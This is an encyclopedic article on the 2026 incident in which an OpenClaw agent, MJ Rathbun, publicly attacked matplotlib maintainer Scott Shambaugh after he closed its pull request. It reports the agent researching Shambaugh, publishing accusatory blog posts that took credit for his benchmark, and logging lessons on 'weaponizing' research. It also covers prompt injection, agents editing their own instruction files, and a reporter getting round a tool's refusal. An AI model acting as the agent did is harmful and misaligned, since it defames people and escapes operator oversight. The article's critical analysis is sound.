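# The AI agent that attacked a matplotlib maintainer after its pull request was rejected (2026)

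## OpenClaw agents, matplotlib and its rule on AI contributions

In February 2026, an AI agent called MJ Rathbun submitted a small code change to matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, declined it. The agent then published blog posts that attacked Shambaugh by name. Its anonymous operator later said that nobody had ordered or reviewed the attack.

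An agent is a program in which a language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, chooses a series of actions and uses tools to carry them out, such as editing code or posting text. The operator is the person who set the agent up, paid for it and could stop it. *ASTELD* (Li, Shu and colleagues, 2026), a scheme for classifying agent platforms, also defines an agent as keeping a record from one session to the next and being able to act without a person approving each step. The agent MJ Rathbun ran on OpenClaw, free software that made such agents easy to set up at home. The later dispute over who did what depends partly on how OpenClaw works.

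### How an OpenClaw agent works

Peter Steinberger, an Austrian developer, wrote the first version of OpenClaw as a weekend project in November 2025. It let him send his computer an instruction by WhatsApp and have a language model carry it out there. *From Agent-Only Social Networks to Autonomous Scientific Research* (Weidener, Brkić et al., 2026) describes the project as it stood in February 2026. A program called the Gateway runs on the user's own machine, takes in messages from 15 or more chat services and passes them to a model. The user can choose a commercial model from Anthropic, OpenAI, DeepSeek or xAI, which the Gateway reaches over the internet, or one that runs on the same machine.

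OpenClaw has no central server. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026), his account of the episode reproduced by the AI Incident Database, Shambaugh concludes that no central company can switch off a misbehaving agent. This is true of OpenClaw itself, but a company that sells access to a model can still close a customer's account if it can tell which account the agent uses.

A language model on its own keeps nothing between requests, so OpenClaw stores information in plain text files in a folder on the user's machine, called the workspace. Clawdbot's *Agent workspace*, a documentation page that still carries the software's first name, lists the standard files. AGENTS.md holds operating instructions, USER.md describes the user, TOOLS.md holds notes about the machine, and SOUL.md sets the agent's character. The agent adds daily notes as it works. OpenClaw's *AGENTS.md* (2026),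 the default template of early January, requires the agent to read SOUL.md, USER.md and the notes from that day and the day before at the start of every session. The line "Don't ask permission. Just do it." follows this list and refers to reading the files, though out of context it looks like permission to do anything.

A session runs roughly like this:

1. Something starts the agent. It may be a message from the operator, or it may be a timer. Bau Lab's *OpenClaw AI Agents*, a guide from a university research group, covers two kinds of timer: a "heartbeat", which starts the agent about every thirty minutes, and "cron" tasks, which run once at a set time.
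2. OpenClaw pastes workspace files into the prompt, the text that the model receives. The model does not have to look for SOUL.md, because the file's contents are already in front of it.
3. The model answers with text or with a request for an action, such as a command to run or a file to change.
4. The Gateway carries out the action and returns the result to the model, which requests the next action, and so on until the task is finished.
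5. The agent saves notes, and later sessions start from them. Whatever it wrote about a closed pull request on one day would come back as input on the next.

A heartbeat runs the agent without anyone typing a message. The operator can leave a short checklist in HEARTBEAT.md for the agent to work from. Shambaugh describes people who start an agent, leave it running and come back a week later to see what it has done. The design permits this, but it does not show that any particular action was taken without human direction. The operator can also send the Gateway a message at any time, and an outsider who sees only the resulting post cannot tell whether a person prompted it. Willison (2026) wrote in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* on 12 February that an OpenClaw agent might well do such a thing on its own, but that a person could just as easily prompt it to.

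The agent can act beyond the machine it runs on by using the command line, the text interface through which programmers run other programs. GitHub, the website where matplotlib and many other open-source projects keep their code and discussions, accepts commands from there. An agent with a GitHub account and its credentials can therefore copy a project, edit the code, run the tests, submit the result, and read and answer the replies. GitHub can also publish a folder of files as a public website, which is how MJ Rathbun's blog was hosted. The agent therefore needed no permission beyond its access for submitting code to publish an essay about a person.

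Such access has a second weakness, which Li and colleagues discuss under the name "lethal trifecta". An agent that holds private data, reads material from strangers and can act on outside services is open to prompt injection, in which somebody hides an instruction in a web page or message and the model follows it as if the operator had written it. An OpenClaw agent usually meets all three conditions, so its behavior can come from the operator's instructions, the model's own continuation of them, or a third party's text.

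### SOUL.md

The Clawdbot documentation describes SOUL.md as the file for the agent's persona, tone and boundaries. An operator might write that the agent is a patient tutor, that it keeps its answers short, and that it must never send email without asking. The file is ordinary prose, which OpenClaw gives to the model at the start of each session without compiling it or checking it against anything.

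A sentence in SOUL.md makes some behaviour more likely and some less likely, but it does not block a command, so Weidener and colleagues overstate its effect when they write that the file "constrains" the agent's behaviour. According to the documentation, the neighbouring file TOOLS.md offers guidance and does not control which tools the agent can use. A boundary in SOUL.md is also only guidance. An operator who wants to be certain that the agent cannot post to a public website has to withhold the credentials.

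The agent can also rewrite SOUL.md. Bau Lab explain that it can read and edit every file in the workspace with the same tools it uses on any other text. Suppose that, after a day of work on scientific software, the model adds a line describing itself as a specialist in that field. OpenClaw loads the line at the next session along with everything the operator wrote, and the prompt may contain nothing to distinguish the two. The model then acts on the line and may add to it, and the operator finds out only by opening the file.

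This makes the file hard to use as evidence. Unless someone kept a history of the edits, the version an operator shares after an incident may differ from the one the operator first wrote and from the one the agent was using when it acted. When Shambaugh first wrote about the attack, he did not know what MJ Rathbun's SOUL.md contained, and he acknowledged that its focus on open-source software might have come from the user or from the agent's own additions. He asked the operator to contact him and say which model the agent ran on and what was in the file.

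### The renamings of January 2026 and Moltbook

The software changed its name twice in one week, so posts from that winter use three names for it. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, raised trademark concerns about the name "Clawdbot", and the project became Moltbot on 27 January 2026. Weidener and colleagues date the change to OpenClaw to 30 January, while Li and colleagues date it to 29 January. According to Li and colleagues, the project had more than 60,000 stars on GitHub by 2 February. Users star a project to bookmark it, so the count measures attention rather than the number of agents running.

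Between the two renamings, on 28 January, Matt Schlicht launched Moltbook, a social network where AI agents post and comment while humans may only read. Schlicht said his own OpenClaw agent had built it. Moltbook claimed 1.5 million registered agents within 72 hours. Researchers at the security company Wiz then found only about 17,000 human owners behind them, or about 88 agents per person, and one researcher showed that a single agent could register hundreds of thousands of accounts. Agents are supposed to return to the site about every four hours. A study that Weidener and colleagues review found no reliable sign of this pattern in the posts, so claims about a vast society of agents running on a schedule deserve some suspicion.

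Moltbook is mostly background to the case, since MJ Rathbun's quarrel with Shambaugh took place on GitHub and on the agent's own blog. Shambaugh wrote that more agents had been acting on their own since the release of OpenClaw and Moltbook two weeks earlier, when many people were giving agents a personality and letting them post in public for the first time. He also pointed out that such agents were hard to trace to a person, because Moltbook required only an unverified X account and OpenClaw didn't require even that.

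### Matplotlib, pull requests and good first issues

Matplotlib is the standard plotting library for Python, with about 130 million downloads a month, according to Shambaugh. As with other open-source projects, anyone may copy and change the code. Maintainers, who are often volunteers, review proposed changes, and only they decide which ones enter the official version.

Contributors propose changes to matplotlib through pull requests. A contributor copies the code, edits the copy, and asks the project to adopt the edit. Maintainers review the proposal, ask questions and request corrections, then merge the change or close the request. Many pull requests address an issue, which is an entry in the project's public list of bugs and requested features. Some issues are labeled "good first issue", which marks a small, well-documented task set aside for new contributors to learn on. An experienced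 maintainer could often fix the problem faster than they could guide a beginner through it, but the project accepts the extra time in the hope that the beginner will stay. Matplotlib generally doesn't assign issues to people. A contributor claims one by opening a pull request, and maintainers may close duplicates. An agent that opens a pull request for a good first issue within minutes therefore takes the learning task away from the new contributor it was meant for.

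By early 2026 reviewers were short of time, because producing a plausible change took almost no effort, while a small number of core developers still had to check each one. The matplotlib developer Tim Hoffmann wrote that agents "change the cost balance between generating and reviewing code" (quoted in Fuqua, *The Agentic Smack-Down*). Shambaugh reported a surge of low-quality contributions, first from people who pasted in a chatbot's output and then, in the weeks before the episode, from agents with no visible human involvement. He gave no count, but other projects reported the same strain. *Regulating the Machine Contributor* (Manita and Amari, 2026) cites an October 2025 discussion of rising AI-written pull requests at SymPy, a Python library for algebra. It also cites curl, a widely used data transfer tool, which stopped offering rewards for security reports on 1 February 2026 after poor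 AI-generated submissions had made sorting the reports unsustainable.

### The rule and its date

Matplotlib's *Contributing guide*, as it stood in June 2026, makes contributors responsible for whatever they submit, even if a tool wrote it. They may use AI to understand existing code, look for ideas, or translate and proofread their comments. They may not submit output they do not fully understand or have not verified, or take on problems they could not solve without AI. Bots and agents may not interact with the project directly, so they may not open issues or pull requests, or comment on GitHub or the project's forum. Maintainers close AI-generated pull requests on good first issues, and they may ban or report to GitHub people who harm the project through irresponsible use of AI. The form for a new pull request includes a question about AI use.

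Manita and Amari write that Shambaugh closed MJ Rathbun's pull request under a "standing prohibition" on autonomous agents. Earlier versions of matplotlib's *Contributing guide* make that less certain. The version shipped with matplotlib 3.10.1 only advised people to be wary of posting AI-written comments, and required anyone who used AI on code to understand the change and be able to explain it. A copy from 21 November 2025 forbids AI-written comments, dismisses the practice of feeding a task to an AI and posting the result, and reserves the right to reject low-value work that appears to come from AI. It has no clause on agents and does not bar the use of AI on good first issues.

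The ban was in matplotlib's policy by 23 February 2026, when Matteo Golin called a vote on adopting the policy word for word at NuttX, an open-source operating system, and circulated wording that included the ban. In a reply on the NuttX mailing list, Jehudi (2026) wanted the ban softened because he saw submission by a bot or agent as a natural next step. Matplotlib therefore added the ban between late November and late February. It is unclear whether it did so before MJ Rathbun's pull request, which Manita and Amari date to 9 February and Fuqua to 10 February.

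The other evidence is weak and mixed. Manita and Amari state that all six organisations in their comparison settled their current positions between 2023 and 2025, which would put matplotlib's ban in the last weeks of 2025. But they also class the formation of matplotlib's policy as untraceable, so this dating counts for little. Larson (2026), in *Automated public shaming of open source maintainers*, wrote on 12 February that matplotlib had a clear policy on generative AI and that the closure followed it, which fits either version. Shambaugh's first account describes the policy as requiring a human in the loop who can demonstrate understanding of the change. Fuqua, writing the week after, also describes a duty of human review, and reports that the maintainer who closed the request referred to the discussion under the original issue. Neither mentions a ban on agents, which slightly favours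 the view that it was added later, though a short summary could easily omit it.

Even if the ban on agents came after 10 February, the November version of the guide already gave matplotlib grounds to close the pull request. It required contributors to understand their changes and be able to explain them, and a pull request that no human had read could not meet that requirement. It also prohibited AI-written comments, so the agent's comments on GitHub broke the rule too.

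## The rejected pull request and the agent's posts about the maintainer

MJ Rathbun's GitHub account was ten days old when the agent turned to matplotlib. Longterm Wiki's *OpenClaw Matplotlib Incident (2026)* (2026), a reference page from 13 February that gets several details wrong, dates the account to 31 January and the agent's first blog posts to 8 February. By 9 February, the agent's profile described it as searching scientific software for small bugs to fix. At matplotlib it picked issue 31130, a possible speed-up that Shambaugh had found, measured and written up himself as a good first issue.

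### The code change

Matplotlib relies on NumPy, a Python library for arrays, which are lists or grids of numbers. To draw a line, a program may hold the horizontal positions of the points in one array and the vertical positions in another, and it has to pair them up. The NumPy function `np.column_stack` does this by turning each array into a column of a grid. Shambaugh's issue proposed a faster route to the same grid, in which `np.vstack` stacks the arrays as rows and `.T` then swaps rows and columns. With two arrays of three numbers the results match:

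```
a = [1, 2, 3]
b = [4, 5, 6]

np.column_stack((a, b))     np.vstack((a, b))     np.vstack((a, b)).T

[[1, 4],                    [[1, 2, 3],           [[1, 4],
 [2, 5],                     [4, 5, 6]]            [2, 5],
 [3, 6]]                                           [3, 6]]
```

The difference lies in how the computer stores the numbers. Malik explains in *When AI Fights Back* that `column_stack` has to interleave them in memory as 1, 4, 2, 5, 3, 6. `vstack` copies each array in one piece, as 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, and `.T` then changes only the order in which NumPy reads the numbers, without moving them.

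The swap is safe for flat arrays like these, but it goes wrong for grids. NumPy's documentation states that `column_stack` leaves two-dimensional arrays as they are and joins them side by side. Two small grids show the problem:

```
A = [[1, 2],      B = [[5, 6],
     [3, 4]]           [7, 8]]

np.column_stack((A, B))     np.vstack((A, B)).T

[[1, 2, 5, 6],              [[1, 3, 5, 7],
 [3, 4, 7, 8]]               [2, 4, 6, 8]]
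```

Both results have two rows and four columns, so Python would report no error and the program would continue with the wrong numbers. Combining a grid with a flat array is also unsafe because, depending on the sizes, `vstack` either stops with an error or puts the numbers in the wrong places.

According to Malik, MJ Rathbun treated the swap as safe when both arrays were flat or both were grids of the same shape. Malik calls this analysis correct, but the example above shows that the swap is not always safe for grids of the same shape. The mistake would have been harmless if the three places the agent changed used flat arrays. Malik reports that the dimensions matched in all three and concludes that the change would have worked.

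The pull request added nine lines and removed nine. nimble, a commenter on the forum network Lemmy, noticed that its description announced changes to three files while the request touched four. The fourth may have been `colors.py`. A machine-generated summary that wrxd shared in *Matplotlib Performance Optimization* mentions a build error in that file caused by mishandling a flat array. If the summary is accurate, the agent had already run into the unsafe case once and had to fix it.

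### The benchmark

The pull request included two measurements in microseconds (millionths of a second). In the slower test, NumPy first had to broadcast the arrays, which means stretching them to a common shape.

| Test | `column_stack` | `vstack().T` | Time saved | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without broadcasting | 20.63 | 13.18 | 36% | 1.57 times as fast |
| With broadcasting | 36.47 | 27.67 | 24% | 1.32 times as fast |

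In the first row, the new version cuts the time from 20.63 to 13.18 microseconds. This saves 7.45 microseconds, or 36%, and makes the call 1.57 times as fast. The pull request described the two results as "36% faster" and "24% faster". As nimble pointed out, these are reductions in time, and the increases in speed are 57% and 32%, so the pull request understated the improvement. The absolute gain was still tiny, since a program would have to make this call about 134,000 times to save one second.

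The figures came from issue 31130, so Shambaugh had already done the measuring. In the copy of the GitHub page kept by Longterm Wiki's *PR #31132*, the pull request introduces the numbers with "According to benchmarks in issue #31130". The agent's later blog posts dropped this credit and presented the 36% figure as the agent's own work.

### 10 and 11 February: the closing and the attack

MJ Rathbun opened the pull request on 10 February, the date shown beside the opening comment on GitHub's page as saved on 20 March. Manita and Amari say it was opened on 9 February and closed on 11 February. The only clock time comes from Malik, who says the agent posted the link to its attack post at 05:23 UTC on 11 February, five hours after Shambaugh closed the request. He says the request had been open for forty minutes. By his figures, the agent opened it at about 23:40 UTC on 10 February, and Shambaugh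 closed it at about 00:20 UTC on 11 February, when it was still 10 February in the United States.

The five-hour gap is less certain than the date. According to Longterm Wiki, the attack post appeared 30 to 40 minutes after the pull request was closed, though this may be a confusion with the 40 minutes the request was open. The agent wrote that going from submission to "public battle" took two hours. Even with these shorter intervals, the pull request was opened on 10 February in US time.

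In a brief closing comment, Shambaugh wrote that, based on its website, the contributor was an OpenClaw agent, and that, per the discussion in 31130, "this issue is intended for human contributors." He raised no objection to the code. According to an MIT Technology Review article excerpted in pbnews' *Online harassment is entering its AI era* (2026), he then went to bed, woke in the middle of the night, checked his email and found that the agent had responded with a blog post about him.

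Later on 11 February, MJ Rathbun published another post describing how it had produced that one. *Two Hours of War* (Rathbun, 2026) lists the commands the agent used. Those under the heading "Research the target" requested Shambaugh's GitHub profile and searched matplotlib for every issue and pull request he had opened. The agent also retrieved the discussion on its own closed pull request. It then wrote the attack post, sent the file to the repository that GitHub used to publish its website, and commented on the closed pull request with a link to the post. The first link had the wrong address, so the agent deleted the comment and posted a corrected one. The comment that Malik times at 05:23 may therefore be the second attempt.

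Willison (2026) reproduced the surviving comment. In it, the agent addressed Shambaugh by his account name, announced "a detailed response about your gatekeeping behavior", and ended with "Judge the code, not the coder. Your prejudice is hurting matplotlib." When it posted the comment, the agent was about eight hours into what Shambaugh later measured as a 59-hour run of activity.

### What the attack post claimed

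The post, "Gatekeeping in Open Source: The Scott Shambaugh Story", was about 1,100 words long by Shambaugh's count and 1,500 by Malik's. It mixed checkable statements with guesses about what Shambaugh was thinking, all in the same confident tone.

The blog post opened with the closing of the pull request. The agent wrote that Shambaugh's reason for closing it was not that the code was wrong or broke anything. This is true, since his comment made no technical criticism. The agent then said he had closed it because he had decided that "AI agents aren't welcome contributors." That is close to the project's rules on unsupervised agents, but the agent presented a project rule as one man's choice. It also left out the reason Shambaugh gave, which was that the project had set this particular task aside. The task was meant for beginners, which someone who read only the blog could not have known.

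The charge of hypocrisy rested on Shambaugh's own work. The agent had found at least seven performance improvements by him that matplotlib had accepted, one of them with a gain of 25%, and *Two Hours of War* condenses the comparison to "his 25% speedup merged, my 36% speedup closed". Shambaugh's first account, on the AI Incident Database, does not dispute the list. He objects to the story that the agent built on it. The comparison fails for several reasons:

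- The 36% was Shambaugh's own measurement of a fix that he had described, so the agent was accusing him of rejecting a discovery that he had made and offered to others.
- An established contributor who speeds up the code doesn't take a learning task away from a newcomer. The agent did not allege that any of his accepted changes had come from reserved issues.
- The two percentages say little without the running times behind them. A 25% cut in a slow operation can save far more than a 36% cut in one that takes 20 microseconds.

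The agent also wrote that Shambaugh had hidden other bots' comments on the issue. Neither Shambaugh nor Malik mentions this, so it remains unconfirmed. If he did hide them, he had grounds to do so under matplotlib's ban on AI-written comments.

The agent's least supported inference from these facts was about Shambaugh's motives. It introduced the passage with "Here's what I think actually happened", which marked it as conjecture. It then said that the pull request had threatened Shambaugh and made up a thought for him, in quotation marks, in which he asked what his value was if an AI could do such work. A few lines later it stated the motive as fact: "It's insecurity, plain and simple." Nothing in his comment or his contribution history supports this. Shambaugh had written instructions for a speed-up so that someone else could make it and get the credit, which a man afraid of losing that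 kind of work to others would be unlikely to do. An opinion about motive is also much harder to disprove than a false statement about a merged change, and this difference matters in defamation law.

The agent framed the dispute as discrimination. One heading read "When Performance Meets Prejudice", and the post closed by asking whether projects would let gatekeepers decide "based on prejudice" or welcome contributions from anyone, "human or AI". This wording appeals to a principle most readers accept, that nobody should reject a person's work over a trait irrelevant to it. The post left out two facts that made being an AI relevant here. Matplotlib had created the task to teach a person, and its rules required a contributor who could understand the change and explain it.

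Shambaugh also reported that the agent had searched beyond GitHub for personal information about him and used it to argue that he was "better than this". The commands in *Two Hours of War* cover only the GitHub part of that research. The personal material had no bearing on whether the pull request should have stayed open, and it turned a complaint about the decision into a profile of Shambaugh.

He also wrote that the agent "presented hallucinated details as truth", meaning details invented by the language model. He did not list them, so it is hard to say how much of the post was fabricated. The parts examined above start from real facts about his contributions and mislead mostly through omission and unsupported inference. A reader who followed the links would have found accepted pull requests under Shambaugh's name, as the post described, and might well have trusted the rest.

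### "Two Hours of War"

MJ Rathbun wrote the second post, dated 11 February, as a work log, with headings for the work done, the obstacles and the next steps. It lists the attack on Shambaugh as a completed task, under "Counterattack". According to the entry, the agent "wrote scathing blog post", published it, linked to "the takedown" from the closed request and "made it a permanent public record". The obstacles it lists are technical. One command needed its full file path, the first link was wrong, and there was some confusion about which folder the blog used. Nothing in the log suggests that the agent checked the accusations or considered whether to publish them.

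The agent drew four lessons: some contributors will block AI submissions whatever their technical merit; research is "weaponizable", since a contributor's history can be used to expose hypocrisy; blog posts create lasting documentation of bad behavior; and it should "fight back" rather than accept discrimination quietly. If the agent also saved these lessons in its workspace notes, it would have had a method ready for the next rejection.

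The agent next planned to monitor whether Shambaugh responded "or doubles down", consider appealing to the other maintainers, keep contributing, and document future incidents to "build a case for AI contributor rights". The first step implies that Shambaugh had not yet replied when the agent wrote the post.

In the second post, the agent repeats the factual weaknesses of the first and adds others. It lists "36% speedup" as the result of its own work. It quotes Shambaugh's sentence about human contributors but cuts the reference to the discussion that explained it, then declares the decision "purely based on contributor identity". It calls the swap safe whenever the arrays have "matching dimensions", the same faulty rule as before. As far as the log shows, the "full-on public battle" it announced consisted of one blog post and one comment, both by the agent. The agent supplied only a date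 for the post, so the blog software probably filled in the listed time of midnight.

### The maintainers' replies

The other maintainers replied on the closed pull request. Jody Klymak wrote, "Oooh. AI agents are now doing personal takedowns. What a world." Tim Hoffmann explained the policy to the agent and described how the balance between generating and reviewing code had changed. Longterm Wiki also quotes him as saying that matplotlib expects the person who runs an agent to review its code before submitting it. That review would have moved some of the work back to the contributor's side and involved a human before the dispute began.

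Shambaugh's reply was long and mild. He offered the agent "grace" and asked for the same in return, because people and agents were still working out how to deal with each other. He explained that speed is only one of a project's concerns, along with trust, the burden of review and the health of the community, and that this issue was meant to help bring in new programmers. He called a public accusation of prejudice "a wholly inappropriate response" to a closed pull request. He said such personal attacks would normally bring an immediate ban, but he held off to see how the situation developed. He wrote that a contributor who disagrees with a decision should start by asking for an explanation. He also asked agents not to lobby the project about its AI policy, and to read an issue's comments and the contributing guide before starting work. He wrote that MJ Rathbun would have learned from either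 one that matplotlib would not accept its contribution.

In his first account, Shambaugh said he had written his long, patient reply mostly for future agents that would come across the page. Whatever an agent reads becomes part of its model's input, so a public statement of what went wrong might influence the next agent that reads it.

Meanwhile, many visitors joined the thread. Some discussed policy or the personhood of AI, and others tried prompt injection on the agent for fun. Longterm Wiki reports 245 thumbs-down reactions and 7 thumbs-up on the comment with the link, and Malik reports more than a hundred thumbs-up on Shambaugh's closing comment. The maintainer Thomas Caswell eventually locked the thread so that only the project's collaborators could comment.

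### The apology and the days after it

Later on 11 February, the agent wrote on the pull request, "You're right that my earlier response was inappropriate and personal", as quoted by Longterm Wiki. It seems to have been answering Shambaugh, who had just used the word "inappropriate". It also published a third post, "Matplotlib Truce and Lessons Learned", in which it admitted that it had "crossed a line", said it was de-escalating, and promised to do better at reading project policies before contributing.

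Malik describes this as a retraction, but the agent left the attack post up. Longterm Wiki reports that the post was "removed or renamed" soon afterwards, which is hard to reconcile with what Shambaugh wrote. On 13 February he was still seeing people side with the agent after following direct links to its blog, and his later account of the operator's message links to the post at its original address. Anyone who searched for his name could therefore find the accusations without seeing the apology, which the agent had put on a separate page.

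The truce was also short. SAS's *A New Frontier for AI Agents* (2026), an article on the software company's blog, reports that the agent followed it with another post about being discriminated against. An agent's apology is text that its model produces in response to the latest input, and nothing forces later sessions to stay consistent with it. The model wrote its conciliatory reply after hostile comments came in, and that reply is weaker evidence of what the agent would do after its next rejection than the same words from a person would be.

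The agent kept working. Manita and Amari record a pull request from the same account to the algebra library SymPy on 11 February. Contributors there recognized the name on 12 February and warned the project's mailing list. Shambaugh published his first account that day and noted that the agent was still proposing changes across open source. On 13 February he published a second account, again explaining why he had closed the matplotlib request. He later reported that the operator left the agent running until about 17 February, six days after the attack post.

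### Should matplotlib have merged the code anyway?

Along with the abuse, the agent made an argument that a fair number of programmers find persuasive. Open-source developers pride themselves on judging contributions by their quality. If a change is correct and makes the software faster, users benefit no matter who or what wrote it, and rejecting it because of the author's identity makes the software worse for the sake of a rule. As the agent put it, "Performance is performance". The argument doesn't depend on the agent's claims about Shambaugh's character, which have been discredited.

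Shambaugh begins his answer, in his second account, by saying the issue was meant as a task for a beginner. Writing it up, describing the solution and running the benchmarks had taken him longer than making the change himself would have. If the only goal had been faster code, he would have made the change and never written the issue. Merging the agent's version would have given matplotlib eighteen changed lines that he could have written in less time, and used up the task he had prepared for a beginner.

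He added that such teaching is "wasted on ephemeral AI agents". This is slightly overstated, since MJ Rathbun did write down lessons from the episode. But those lessons were about how to expose the next person who turned it down. Teaching a beginner can benefit the project, because one who stays may later review other people's code.

The argument from merit also leaves out the work of review. A maintainer has to read a change before anyone can know that it is good, and this one had a partly wrong safety rule and a description that gave the wrong number of files. A maintainer can ask a human contributor about the rule and learn from the reply whether they understand it. Matplotlib requires a human who can explain the change, so reviewers don't have to find such errors alone. Some correct code will go unmerged as a result, and Shambaugh acknowledged in his reply to the agent that the maintainers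 keep reassessing that balance. In the same reply, he argued that a library for visual communication needs people to judge its results. This is his weakest point here, since the change affected speed and was supposed to leave every chart the same.

According to Malik, Hoffmann ran the benchmark on arrays of different sizes and found a clear advantage only above about 3,000 elements. Below that, the results were inconsistent and varied with the hardware. Another contributor, Antony Lee, found that the crossover came at different sizes on different machines. The maintainers, including Shambaugh, decided that the improvement was too fragile and machine-dependent to be worth the effort, and Shambaugh wrote that the code "wouldn't have been merged anyway".

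A reader named John objected in the comments that this undercuts the first answer. He argued that a human beginner's work would have been rejected too, and that the beginner would have been annoyed at the wasted time. In his view, Shambaugh could have avoided the drama by declining the change on performance grounds. Another commenter, Iori, replied that a pull request can fail for two reasons at once, and that a human would at least have learned something from the rejection.

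Iori is right that the reasons are compatible, but John has a point about the issue itself, which offered beginners a task that the project turned out not to want. John's alternative was not available on the night of 10 February. Malik writes that matplotlib had closed the issue as "not planned" before the agent submitted anything, which would mean that the maintainers already knew they didn't want the change. Shambaugh says that decision came in later discussion, and his comment closing the pull request supports him, since it would make little sense to reserve an abandoned task for human contributors. When he closed the pull request, he still believed in the speed-up he had measured. Later benchmarks show that matplotlib lost nothing by the rejection, but they were not the reason for it, so the decision has to be justified by the learning task and the rule about human contributors.

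## How readers and the press received the story

Shambaugh published his first account at 16:22 UTC on 12 February, about 35 hours after the agent linked to its attack post on GitHub. Much of the press took his side. PC Gamer's *A human software engineer rejected an AI agent's code change request* quoted his complaint at length, and Spiers, in *Revenge of the Angry Bot*, called the agent "persistently troll-like". Readers were more divided, and Shambaugh tried to measure how they split.

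### The estimate that a quarter of comments sided with the agent

In his second account, on 13 February, Shambaugh wrote that about a quarter of the online comments he had seen sided with the agent. He said this generally happened where someone had linked directly to the agent's blog, not where people had read his post or the full GitHub discussion.

The figure is Shambaugh's own impression, and he was the target of the attack. He gave no count or list of sites, and he did not say what he treated as siding with the agent. A reader could agree with the agent that matplotlib should judge code on its merits but reject its claim that Shambaugh was insecure and prejudiced. John, the commenter who thought Shambaugh should have declined the change on performance grounds, also wrote that he considered the agent a victim, but he didn't endorse its claims about Shambaugh's motives. It is unclear whether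 he would belong in the quarter.

The pattern with direct links is plausible, since the attack post left out the reason for the rejection. But people who share an AI agent's blog may also gather in places already friendly to AI agents. On the closed pull request, where visitors could read the whole exchange, reactions to the agent's comment were overwhelmingly negative. This fits what Shambaugh saw, though visitors to matplotlib's GitHub page probably tend to side with its maintainers anyway.

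Others soon repeated the estimate without its qualifications. The Decoder's *Developer targeted by AI hit piece warns society cannot handle AI agents* put it under the heading "About a quarter of commenters believe the agent". A comment below Shambaugh's post, signed by another OpenClaw agent, called it "the 25% persuasion rate".

Shambaugh's own view of the damage also varied. Financial Express' *It got rejected. Then it wrote a hit piece* (2026) quotes him describing the attack as "ineffectual as it was", but in his second account he said it "has been effective". The attack persuaded some strangers, but it did not get the code merged, and Shambaugh reported no lost job or other lasting harm.

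### Why accusing is cheaper than checking

Shambaugh explained the agent's success by the "bullshit asymmetry principle", also known as Brandolini's law, which holds that refuting a false claim takes far more effort than making one. He did not think the people who believed the agent were foolish, since the post was well written and nobody can investigate every claim they read.

The charge of hypocrisy, which set Shambaugh's merged speed-up against the agent's rejected one, takes work to check. To see why the comparison fails, a reader has to open issue 31130, read up on good first issues and look up the running times of both changes. If that takes twenty minutes, a thousand readers would need about 330 hours between them, while the agent had to write the sentence only once. Shambaugh could check it for them, and he spent hours on his first account, but a rebuttal helps only the readers who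 see it.

Accusing someone has long taken less work than checking the accusation. Language models make accusing easier still but leave most of the work of checking. A person with a grudge used to need an evening or more to research somebody and write the attack, which limited how many people they could go after. Shambaugh wrote that one person running a hundred agents could now reach thousands. People harassed private individuals online long before OpenClaw, and Matias (2026) noted in a post on the social network Mastodon that they have long used bots to do it. Shambaugh therefore went too far when he wrote that this sort of targeted defamation had generally been reserved for public figures.

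*Does AI Cheapen Talk?* (Hernández-Lagos and Wright, 2026) reported experiments on job applications and pitches to investors, which are informative partly because a good one takes knowledge and effort to produce. It estimated that giving applicants and entrepreneurs ChatGPT lowered the accuracy of employers and investors by 4–9%. The paper's model also allows for the opposite result, depending on whether AI improves experts' applications more than everyone else's. The experiments involved people promoting themselves rather than attacking others, so the size of the effect may not carry over. The mechanism is still relevant because a long, well-organised accusation no longer shows that anybody worked on it.

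Shambaugh argued more broadly that hiring, journalism, law and public debate all rest on the assumption that reputations are hard to build and hard to destroy, and that every action can be traced to an individual. It is doubtful that reputations were ever hard to destroy, since a false rumour could ruin someone long before AI. But his argument requires only that attacking a person used to take time and carry some risk of exposure, both of which are reduced when an agent with an anonymous operator does it.

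### The invented quotations in Ars Technica

On 13 February, at 2:40 pm Eastern time, the technology news site Ars Technica published *After a routine code rejection, an AI agent published a hit piece*, by Benj Edwards, its senior AI reporter, and Kyle Orland, its senior gaming editor. A copy survives on a third party's website. The article described the GitHub discussion and then attributed three two-sentence passages to Shambaugh's blog. One ended with a call for "tools and norms" to protect communities built on volunteer effort.

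Shambaugh had written none of this. He said so on his blog, added that Ars had never contacted him, and asked for a correction and an explanation. The retraction notice, which MediaPost's *AI Goes Awry* (2026) reproduced, gives the removal time as 4:22 pm the same day, so the article was up for an hour and 42 minutes. TheWrap's *Ars Technica Fires Reporter Over AI-Generated Quotes* (2026) dates the removal two days later, probably because the editor's statement appeared then.

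Shambaugh had set up his blog to block AI agents from scraping it, so he guessed that the writers had asked a chatbot for quotations and that it had made some up when it could not open the page. Edwards gave a different explanation on 15 February. According to TheWrap, he was in bed with COVID and a fever when he tried to extract verbatim passages from Shambaugh's post with an experimental tool built on Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. The tool refused on content-policy grounds because the post dealt with harassment. Edwards pasted the text into ChatGPT to find out why, mistook a paraphrase it produced for Shambaugh's own words, and did not check it against the blog.

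The surviving copy fits Edwards's version better. One of the false passages describes open-source maintainers as "supply chain gatekeepers", and Shambaugh's real post, as quoted by Willison, contains the phrase "supply chain gatekeeper". A model without access to the post would have been unlikely to produce that phrase. The false passages therefore look like loose paraphrases of what Shambaugh wrote, which may be why two journalists found nothing odd about them.

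Ken Fisher, the editor-in-chief, published a statement on 15 February. 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* quotes it at length. Fisher called the quotations "a serious failure of our standards", said they broke the site's written policy on AI, and apologised to readers and to Shambaugh. A review of recent work had found no other cases. Edwards took full responsibility the same day. He said that he and Orland had written the article's text themselves and that Orland had no part in the error.

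On 27 February the site's creative director, Aurich Lawson, closed the readers' comment thread, announcing that Ars had taken "the appropriate internal steps" and would publish a guide to its use of AI. By the next day Edwards's author page described him in the past tense. Harrison Dupré reported in *Ars Technica Fires Reporter After AI Controversy Involving Fabricated Quotes*, for the news site Futurism, that Ars had dismissed Edwards. Ars and its owner, Condé Nast, did not reply to her questions, and Edwards said he was unable to comment.

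### Was this accountability working?

In his third account, written after Fisher's statement but before the dismissal, Shambaugh called the affair an example of trust and reputation working as they should. Ars depended on its readers' trust and knew that inventing quotations would damage that trust. Readers who knew whom to blame and which principle was at stake left more than 1,300 comments under its statement. Nobody could put that kind of pressure on MJ Rathbun, whose operator had not come forward.

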